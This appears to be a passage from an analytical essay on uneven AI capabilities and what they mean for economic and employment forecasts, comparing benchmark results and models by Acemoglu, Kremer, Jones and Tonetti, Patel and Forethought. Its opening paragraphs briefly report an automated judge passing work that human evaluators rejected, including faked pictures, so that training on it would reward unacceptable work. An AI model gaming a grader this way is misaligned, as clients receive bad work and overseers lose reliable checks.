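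The freelance projects belong mostly in the lower left. A company could give the same brief and files to a thousand agents, but it would have trouble checking the results. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened each piece of work in the proper software, and tuned it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.33 percent. A model trained on this judge's verdicts would often be rewarded for work that clients would reject.

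The judge failed for much the same reason as the workers. Catching a fake picture requires opening the 3D model and examining it. Imperfect checking can still help within a project. The agents did better when a second agent criticized each draft and sent it back for revision.

In *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, Shu (2026) argues mathematically that a model's gains will be uneven if training keeps changing it mostly in a few directions, and that making the model larger won't necessarily fix this. The theory predicts that extra training goals can revive neglected abilities, but it still needs testing on real systems.

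*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports an experiment on a small puzzle with two parts. The first is to add up five groups of numbers on a board. The second is to predict something about the next board, using one of those sums and a setting carried over from earlier boards. A network that learned the second part learned the first only unevenly, which explained some of its mistakes. Similarly, a large model rewarded only for the final result may learn the supporting skills only partially.

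Ease of practice doesn't explain everything, even in programming. On GDPx, a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, the best score in early November was only 12.0, by Claude Opus 5.5 (SemiAnalysis, *GDPx*). GPT-6.2 Astra later took the overall lead, but Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it bad at software engineering, which is among the easiest kinds of work to practice repeatedly. A company's choices about what to train must matter too. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) suggests combining several models, since they have different weaknesses and can cover for each other.

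### Why computer use lagged

Patel's test case is computer use, where success is easy to verify but tasks on live websites are hard to replay. He thinks the difficulty of replaying tasks is a large part of why agents improved more slowly at computer use than at programming. Companies can build copies of common programs such as Slack and Gmail, but this still takes a lot of human labor. He expects rapid progress once AI can build accurate copies on its own.

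Patel mentions two other explanations. Models see much less good visual material than text during pretraining, and video quickly fills the context window. Companies may also have invested less in computer use because programming tools were easier to build and sell.

The recent gains fit all of these explanations. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's score on the offline OSWorld tasks rose from 65.7 to 72.6 percent. OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional environments, which supports Patel's view and also suggests more investment. But Astra's vision improved too, and its score on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of finding things on a screen, rose from 76.9 to 92.7 percent. Its score for finding details in very long inputs rose from 73.8 to 96.3 percent. Because these improvements came in the same release, nobody outside the company can tell which one helped most.

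A controlled experiment could tell them apart. Researchers could take one model and 20 office programs it has never practiced on, build replayable copies of ten, and train the model only on those. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too little replay | Large gains on the ten copied programs, small gains on the others |
| Too little visual data | Large gains on all 20, even without practice, if the model gets each screen as text |
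| Too little room in the context window | Good results on short tasks and poor results on long ones, until the window grows |
| Too little investment | Gains per dollar similar to those in programming |
| Practice generalizes broadly | Similar gains on the copied programs and the others |

Several of these could be true at once, so the size of each effect would matter more than a single winner.

### Will broad training fill the gaps?

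The last row is the bet AI companies are making. If they train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, the models may acquire general skills such as planning, recovering from errors and working for weeks on a vague goal. Those skills would then carry over to law, business and politics, even if the models had never trained on lawsuits or elections. Supporters point out that language researchers once worked on translation, summarization and many other tasks as separate problems, and that larger models trained on more data solved nearly all of them. In the strongest version of the claim, a model with enough RLVR could have advised Johnson in his 1948 Senate race better than he advised himself.

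ARC Prize reported near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3, which are some evidence for this because the private games were unfamiliar. But those games are small and have clear rules, and the models may have been trained on similar ones. The rise in scores on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5 to 15.8 percent is better evidence in one respect, because the projects are varied and no program can reliably check them. It isn't proof either, because the companies also buy examples of this kind of work from experts.

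Patel answers that if models have trouble transferring skills from short tasks to long ones, they probably can't transfer them from office tasks to building a company. This is reasonable, but generalization can be partial. A model could learn to plan well from programming without learning how juries react. It would then handle much of a lawsuit well but fail at the part that lawyers learn in court.

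A convincing test would exclude an entire kind of slow work from training, such as running a small shop for a year. Researchers would train several versions of one model with increasing amounts of RLVR on other tasks, then have each version run several shops. Profits that rose steadily with the amount of training would support the companies' view, while profits that leveled off as scores on checkable tasks kept rising would support Patel's. The test would be slow and expensive, and companies have a commercial reason to train on every valuable kind of work. Their models may become good at running shops through direct practice, but that wouldn't show whether training on other tasks would have been enough.

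### The consultants' frontier

Dell'Acqua and colleagues introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" in a 2023 field experiment with management consultants. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Karpathy usually gets the credit for the related phrase "jagged intelligence."

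Current models probably have much less trouble with consulting assignments. OpenAI's models are still improving on GDPval v2, which includes consulting, and the best models now match professionals on most of the shorter assignments in the original GDPval. The limit of what AI can do has moved toward work that is harder to check, such as 3D design, or that can't be tested with a fixed brief.

Despite these scores, AI could still make a consultant's work worse. GDPval measures what a model produces alone, while the 2023 experiment measured people who used AI and had to decide when to trust it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but its users also have less reason to check each answer. An analyst who has seen GPT-6.2 Astra pick the right figures from a spreadsheet 20 times in a row may not check the 21st answer, even if that question is among the 37.5 percent that the model doesn't get right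 every time.

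## What uneven capabilities do to economic forecasts

Economic forecasters have to turn AI's scores on separate tasks into a prediction about whole jobs, companies or countries. The easiest way is to average the scores and assume that an AI averaging 90 percent can do about 90 percent of the work. This estimate can be far off for an AI with uneven capabilities, and the size of the error varies with how the tasks depend on one another.

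Three hypothetical systems do a job with ten equally important tasks. Each averages 90.5, where 100 means doing a task as well as a good professional.

| Scores on the ten tasks | If the tasks' values add up | If a shortage of one task limits the others | If every step has to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5 on all ten | 90.5% | 90.5% | 37% |
| 95 on nine, 50 on one | 90.5% | 87% | 32% |
| 100 on nine, 5 on one | 90.5% | 34% | 5% |

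If the values of the tasks are added together, a forecaster needs only the average. Otherwise, very weak performance on one task can wipe out most of the value of perfect performance on nine others. Economists use all three rules, which is one reason their forecasts for AI differ so much.

### Adding up savings

The simplest rule treats the gain from each task as separate. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses it to estimate the effect on a whole economy:

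productivity gain = share of GDP from the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI affects tasks that produce 5 percent of GDP and makes them 15 percent cheaper, productivity rises by 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75 percent. Over ten years, that is less than 0.1 percentage points a year, about the size of Acemoglu's forecast as Jones and Tonetti summarize it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They also cite Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs and got 0.7 points a year. That would require AI to affect something like 35 percent of GDP and make those tasks 20 percent cheaper.

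Under this rule, AI's failure at one task doesn't reduce the savings on any other task. That is realistic for separate products, such as logos and translations, but less realistic for the steps of a single project, since cheap drawings don't help much if the builder still waits a year for a permit.

The formula is also an approximation for small changes. If half of a company's tasks became free, the formula would predict a 50 percent gain, but the company could move its workers to the other half and at least double its output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's paper sets aside AI's effect on research, and argues that even a moderate shift toward research that uses a lot of computation could double productivity growth. This is a serious omission for a long-range forecast, because new ideas can keep raising output for decades, while a cheaper task gives a one-time saving.

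### When every step has to succeed

In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) models production as a set of tasks in which a mistake in any one can ruin the product, so the model multiplies the tasks' quality levels instead of adding them. He named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure in cold weather led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Preparing a small company's taxes is work of this kind. Patel's essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) gives even odds that AI will be able to do it from start to finish by 2028, including chasing missing receipts, emailing people for invoices and sending in the form. Suppose the work has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95 percent of the time. The chance of a correct tax return is

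0.95^10 ≈ 60 percent.

If the agent is right only half the time at one step, such as deciding which purchases are business expenses, the chance falls to

0.95^9 × 0.5 ≈ 32 percent.

The average score for a step has dropped only from 95 to 90.5 percent, but the chance of a correct return has almost halved. The calculation assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent, that any mistake spoils the return and that nobody catches it. If someone caught half of the mistakes at each of the ten original steps, the agent would succeed 78 percent of the time instead of 60.

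The value of fixing a weak step also depends on how reliable the other steps are. Raising the weak step from 50 to 95 percent adds 28 points to the chance of a correct return. If the other nine steps were only 80 percent reliable, the same improvement would add 6 points. So as AI gets better at most of a job, a person who is good at the rest can become more valuable.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds the worker's time to this model. A worker divides her hours among the tasks, and spending longer on a task improves its quality. If a machine takes over some tasks, she has more time for the others. Imas works through the model in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* and calls this the focus effect.

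For example, suppose Ana spends one hour on each of ten tasks and the quality of each is 1. A machine takes over five tasks and does each with quality θ (theta). She now spends two hours on each of the others, which doubles their quality. Total output goes from 1 to

θ^5 × 2^5 = (2θ)^5.

The company breaks even if the machine is half as good as Ana. Output rises more than tenfold if the machine's quality is 0.8 and falls by two thirds if it is 0.4. A modest improvement in the machine can therefore turn a bad investment into a very good one. Gans and Goldfarb also find that companies may have to automate several tasks together, because automating one changes the return on automating others. Adoption can therefore happen in jumps even if AI improves smoothly.

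The focus effect requires work that gets much better when a person spends more time on it. Research and advice for clients may qualify. The tax return doesn't, because most steps are already 95 percent reliable. Even if a person used her extra time to make nine steps perfect, an AI that got the tenth step right half the time would limit the success rate to 50 percent, below the original 60 percent.

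### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses a model between these two, in which a shortage of one task limits output but more of another can partly make up for it. In the form that Jones and Tonetti use,

output = [sum over tasks of weight × (amount of the task)^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

The number σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. For ten equally weighted tasks and σ = 0.5, the formula simplifies to

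output = 1 ÷ (0.1/y₁ + 0.1/y₂ + … + 0.1/y₁₀),

where each y is the amount of one task. At first, ten workers each do one task and every y is 1, so output is 1. Perfect automation makes the amount of a task unlimited, so its term in the sum becomes zero.

| Tasks automated | Workers stay at their old tasks | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 times | 1 ÷ (0.5/2) = 4 times |
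| Nine | 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 times | 1 ÷ (0.1/10) = 100 times |

In the last column, after five tasks have been automated, two workers do each remaining task, and after nine, all ten do the last one. The example assumes that machines cost nothing and do their tasks perfectly, and that workers are equally good at everything and need no retraining. It also leaves out land, energy and raw materials. A displaced bookkeeper can't immediately do a surgeon's work, so the gains would probably be closer to the middle column for some years.

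Most of the gain in output comes from the later tasks to be automated. Automating the first five tasks multiplies output by 2 or 4, and automating the next four multiplies it by a further 5 or 25. An AI system that excels at half of all tasks therefore produces only a small part of what it would if it excelled at all of them.

The choice of σ matters as much as the number of automated tasks. Automating five tasks raises output by only 19 percent if σ is 0.2 and workers don't move to other tasks, but multiplies it by 16 if σ is 0.8. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published an article by Jones, reports a calculation in which replacing all cognitive labor, half of the economy's inputs, raises GDP by 19 percent. The match with σ = 0.2 may be a coincidence, but anyone who quotes the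 19 percent should also state the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital, which is related to σ but not the same.

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy. With σ = 0.5 and no movement of workers, unlimited free software would raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 percent. Computing has already had a similar history. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its users are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because they still have to decide what to calculate.

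### How fast the links disappear

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to US data. They estimate that if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would not have happened, even with the same improvements in machines. Companies gained mostly by moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. The weakest part of the study is its measurement of which tasks companies had automated each year, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and themselves call "heroic".

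The model then projects growth under two assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of past automation, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and income becomes infinite around 2060. This explosion happens only after machines take over the last tasks that people do. The infinite income is a result of the equations, and a real economy would run into limits that the model leaves out.

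These results are preliminary. In an earlier version, Jones and Tonetti projected output only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than without any acceleration. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that even their fastest scenario is too slow. In that scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent because they think automation will happen earlier. The main disagreement is about when machines will be able to do the tasks that are weak links, since a task stops limiting growth once a machine can do it.

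The model has no measure of sample efficiency, but the dates depend on it. If AI needs thousands of examples or attempts to learn a task, companies will automate common tasks first, and rare or local ones may remain weak links for a long time. If AI can learn a task by watching someone do it for a week, the remaining weak links could disappear quickly.

### From tasks to jobs

Many forecasts of unemployment start from exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could help with. Imas cites a widely quoted 2023 estimate that language models could affect at least 10 percent of tasks for 80 percent of US workers, and at least half for 19 percent. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that such numbers, which people often take as predictions of job losses, overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because a company still needs someone to do the remaining tasks.

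In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Jones reports that there are now more radiologists and that they earn more. He attributes this to the work they do besides reading scans. He expects wages to fall for Uber drivers, because AI may take over their entire job.

Imas adds that companies have more reason to automate a job that consists of few tasks. A company that spent $10 million automating a task would save all of the workers' wages if it were the last task they did, but would still have to employ someone if 19 others remained. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, although consultants score higher on exposure. A reader of the essay pointed out that, as a result, a worker with many tasks could become more valuable for years and then suddenly lose the job.

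Even if every worker keeps some tasks, a company may need fewer workers. Suppose each worker's output grows by a factor g and prices fall in proportion. If ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices, then

number of workers needed = old number × g^(ε − 1).

If output per worker doubles and ε is 0.5, the industry needs 29 percent fewer workers. If ε is 1.5, it needs 41 percent more. Employment can therefore fall in one industry and rise in another, even if both have the same AI and the same exposure to it.

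*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) ranks jobs by how readily reinforcement learning can train AI to do their tasks. This ranking should be a better guide than exposure to where machines could work alone. But according to the paper, it doesn't predict net employment, which also depends on whether the saved wages cover the cost of training and on how much demand grows.

### What the forecasts assume about learning

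Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken said on Patel's podcast in 2025 that even if AI progress stopped completely, companies could collect enough data to automate white-collar tasks within five years. Patel replied that less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would disappear, because models that can't build up context can do many tasks but can't work as employees.

The two claims are surprisingly compatible. Bricken was talking about tasks and Patel about employment, and AI could take over most tasks in an office while every worker kept a few. A loss of just under 25 percent would also be enormous compared with any past recession. Bricken and Patel disagree about whether training prepared in advance can replace experience at a particular workplace. Bricken's view is most plausible for common tasks, where many customers share the cost of training, and Patel's is most plausible for tasks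 specific to one workplace.

Patel also gives even odds that AI will be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does by 2032. He reasons that nobody has an obvious way to add this kind of learning to current models, but that seven years is a long time in AI. An author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied with even odds for the end of 2028 and said this was their only serious disagreement. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first and then to speed up research so much that discoveries that would otherwise come in 2032 are made within the same year.

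This reply assumes that research has no lasting weak link of its own. Programming could become almost free while choosing experiments, waiting for results and obtaining computing power stayed as slow as before. With ten equally weighted research tasks and σ = 0.5, free programming would speed up research by 11 percent if researchers stayed at their old tasks and 23 percent if they moved to the remaining ones. Programming probably makes up more than a tenth of AI research, but it would have to make up around two thirds for research to go nine times as fast, even if researchers moved.

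In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says he would be willing to bet that overall demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. Programming is where AI has had the most training, but Patel thinks software engineers regularly face problems far from anything in the training data. His forecast follows from the O-ring and weak-link models if engineers still have essential tasks that AI does badly, and if customers want much more software once it is cheaper. It could fail if AI learned those tasks too, or if companies had already bought most of the software they wanted.

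### Forethought on data shortages

The research organization Forethought defends a much faster forecast. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) accepts that today's AI needs far too much data to learn every job. It expects AI to solve this problem in three phases:

1. AI systems become as good as people at AI research, partly through training on large amounts of human work.
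2. They improve AI software faster and faster inside data centers, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. One result is a learning method that needs as little data as a person does, or less.
3. Companies use this method to teach AI the rest of the economy's jobs.

For the last phase, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months, which would provide more than 300 years of experience per job. Forethought guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the second phase.

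The need for better training data would delay AI progress. AI companies now improve their data by paying experts and by using software that people built. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples itself. AI also learned current techniques from millions of human explanations, which won't exist for techniques it invents. Forethought argues that these problems slow each step of progress but don't prevent acceleration.

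A numerical example shows what this requires. Suppose four successive improvements would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months without data problems.

| Effect of data problems | Months per step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | 22.5 |
| Every step takes 50 percent longer | 18, 9, 4.5, 2.25 | 33.75 |
| The delay factor starts at 1.5 and doubles each time | 18, 18, 18, 18 | 72 |

Forethought's conclusion holds in the second row, where the handicap stays the same, but the acceleration disappears in the third. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant handicap, such as that every new technique starts without a library, though nobody has measurements of systems above human level.

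The forecast also depends on the learning method working equally well outside the data center. Forethought distinguishes a trained network, which often fails at unfamiliar tasks, from the method that trained it, which can be reused elsewhere. For example, the method behind AlphaZero learned both chess and Go. This is a good distinction, but methods can be uneven too. EfficientZero V2 did very well in some Atari games and scored almost nothing in others, and self-distillation worked better for new facts than for mathematics.

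Companies may also refuse to share their data, since a rival could benefit from it. Forethought suggests that AI developers could pay very high prices for the data or train a private model for each company. Private models would protect trade secrets, but each would have to learn from the work of far fewer than 1,000 people, which makes efficient learning even more important.

Forethought's one-year estimate is conditional and has no calendar date. Forethought says data shortages might significantly delay the first phase, and a shortage of computing power could plausibly block the second. Forethought can therefore agree with Patel about the next few years and still expect much faster change afterward.

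### Revenue, adoption and employment as evidence

In December 2025, Patel argued that companies would pay trillions of dollars a year for AI as capable as knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions in wages. He put AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of those wages. He expected revenue to reach hundreds of billions by 2030 without AI having automated all knowledge work, so rapid revenue growth alone wouldn't prove him wrong.

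Revenue is an imperfect guide to how much human work AI does. If AI does a task for a tenth of what a person would charge, $100 billion of revenue could correspond to a trillion dollars of human work. Similarly, Jones observes that computers are everywhere, but that their rapidly falling prices have limited their share of the economy's income. On the other hand, people use AI for many things that they would never have paid anyone to do.

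Surveys that count how many companies use AI, or how many see any effect on their earnings, can mislead too. The share of companies reporting an effect could stay flat while the gains grew at those that already had them. Competition may also push companies to pass some of their savings on to customers through lower prices, and those savings would not appear in profits.

A more direct test of the weak-link model would compare gains in a single task with gains in finished products. Suppose AI triples the amount of code that a company's programmers write, and coding makes up 40 percent of the work behind a release. With σ = 0.5 and nobody changing tasks, releases rise by only 36 percent:

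1 ÷ (0.4/3 + 0.6) ≈ 1.36.

By the same formula, even unlimited free coding would raise releases by only 67 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show that a huge gain in one task can come with only a modest gain in finished products.

Employment figures for beginners are also hard to interpret. If employment fell among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, one reason could be that AI can do a newcomer's work but lacks an experienced worker's knowledge of the company. A simpler explanation would be that companies facing any uncertainty cut hiring before they fire anyone, which affects young people most because they are the ones looking for their first jobs.

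### Uneven abilities or slow adoption?

AI's effect on the economy so far may be limited because AI can't do enough, or because companies are slow to use what it can do. These explanations are hard to distinguish using national statistics. For example, total output rises by 10 percent whether a fifth of companies use AI and each of them produces 50 percent more, or all companies use it and each produces 10 percent more. But in the first case most of the benefit is still to come as adoption spreads, while in the second further gains require better AI.

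Patel calls the slow-adoption explanation a "cope," an excuse for models that lack important abilities. He borrows Byrnes's argument that skilled immigrants fit into an unfamiliar economy right away, and that human-level AI could too. Patel adds that AI would be easier to bring into a company than a new employee, because it could read all the company's messages in minutes.

This argument is persuasive for AI that can do everything a person can, but it doesn't settle the matter for current systems. A company can hire an immigrant for an existing job, while an uneven AI system can do only parts of one. Someone has to divide the job, decide which parts to give the AI, and arrange for its work to be checked. Uneven abilities are therefore one cause of slow adoption. Electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy, according to Jones, and companies also had to reorganize their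 work to benefit from them.

The best evidence would come from companies that already use AI heavily. Suppose their programmers write three times as much code but release only slightly more software. Reluctance to use AI can't explain the difference, so weak links become a more likely explanation. Slow adoption could still explain part of it if teams haven't yet reorganized testing and planning around faster coding.

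New companies would provide a cleaner comparison because they have no old departments or habits to change. If slow adoption is the main problem, companies founded around AI should soon produce the same goods with far fewer people and take customers from older rivals. If uneven abilities are the main problem, new companies will have to hire people for the same difficult tasks as everyone else. An older company could run a similar test by giving different models to two equally reorganized teams. If the team with the better model did much better, that would show that model ability still matters after reorganization.

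### Which observations would favor each forecast

| Forecast | What it assumes about AI's learning | What would favor it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu: under 0.1 points of extra productivity growth a year | AI makes a limited set of existing tasks cheaper | Productivity growth stays close to its old trend after most companies have adopted AI |
| Jones and Tonetti, continuing past patterns: 2.5% growth by 2075 | People remain necessary for some tasks for decades | Many industries show large gains in single tasks and small gains in finished output |
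| Bayesian Investor: at least 30% growth by 2040 | AI soon learns the remaining tasks | Physical work and local office tasks need fewer people each year, and growth rises well above its historical rate by the early 2030s |
| Patel: under 25% of white-collar employment lost if progress had stopped in 2025 | Prepared training can't replace experience at a workplace | A 2025 model still can't hold a whole job, even with excellent data and software |
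| Bricken: white-collar tasks automated within five years in the same situation | Enough examples can teach almost any office task | The same old model takes over one task after another as companies collect data |
| Patel: human-like learning at work by 2032 | It needs methods that will take years to develop | In 2029, agents still learn far less than people do in their first six months, but the gap is shrinking steadily |
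| The *AI 2027* author: the same by the end of 2028 | AI research speeds up its own discovery | New learning methods appear much faster once AI does most of the research |
| Patel: more demand for software engineers in 2028 than in 2026 | Engineers keep essential tasks that AI does badly | Jobs and pay for engineers both rise |
| Forethought: most work in competitive industries automated within a year of a software intelligence explosion | AI develops a learning method as efficient as a person's, and it works outside the data center | A method developed on digital tasks learns unfamiliar real jobs from a human amount of data |

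Nobody can directly test the claims that assume AI progress halted in 2025, because progress continued. Researchers could approximate the test by giving a 2025 model new data and a modern harness, as long as they didn't train it on the outputs of later models.

The bet on software engineers needs a measure of demand that includes both jobs and pay. If the number of engineers rises while their pay falls sharply, the cause may be a larger supply of people who can program with AI's help. If pay rises while entry-level jobs disappear, experienced engineers may be gaining at the expense of beginners, and total demand may have risen or fallen.

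Growth over the next few years will be weak evidence about the longer forecasts. In the weak-link model, an economy can look almost normal when machines do half of tasks, then change enormously when they do nearly all of them. Slow growth in 2027 therefore wouldn't rule out explosive growth later. A better early sign would be how much data AI needs to take over the next task, especially one that only a single company needs done.
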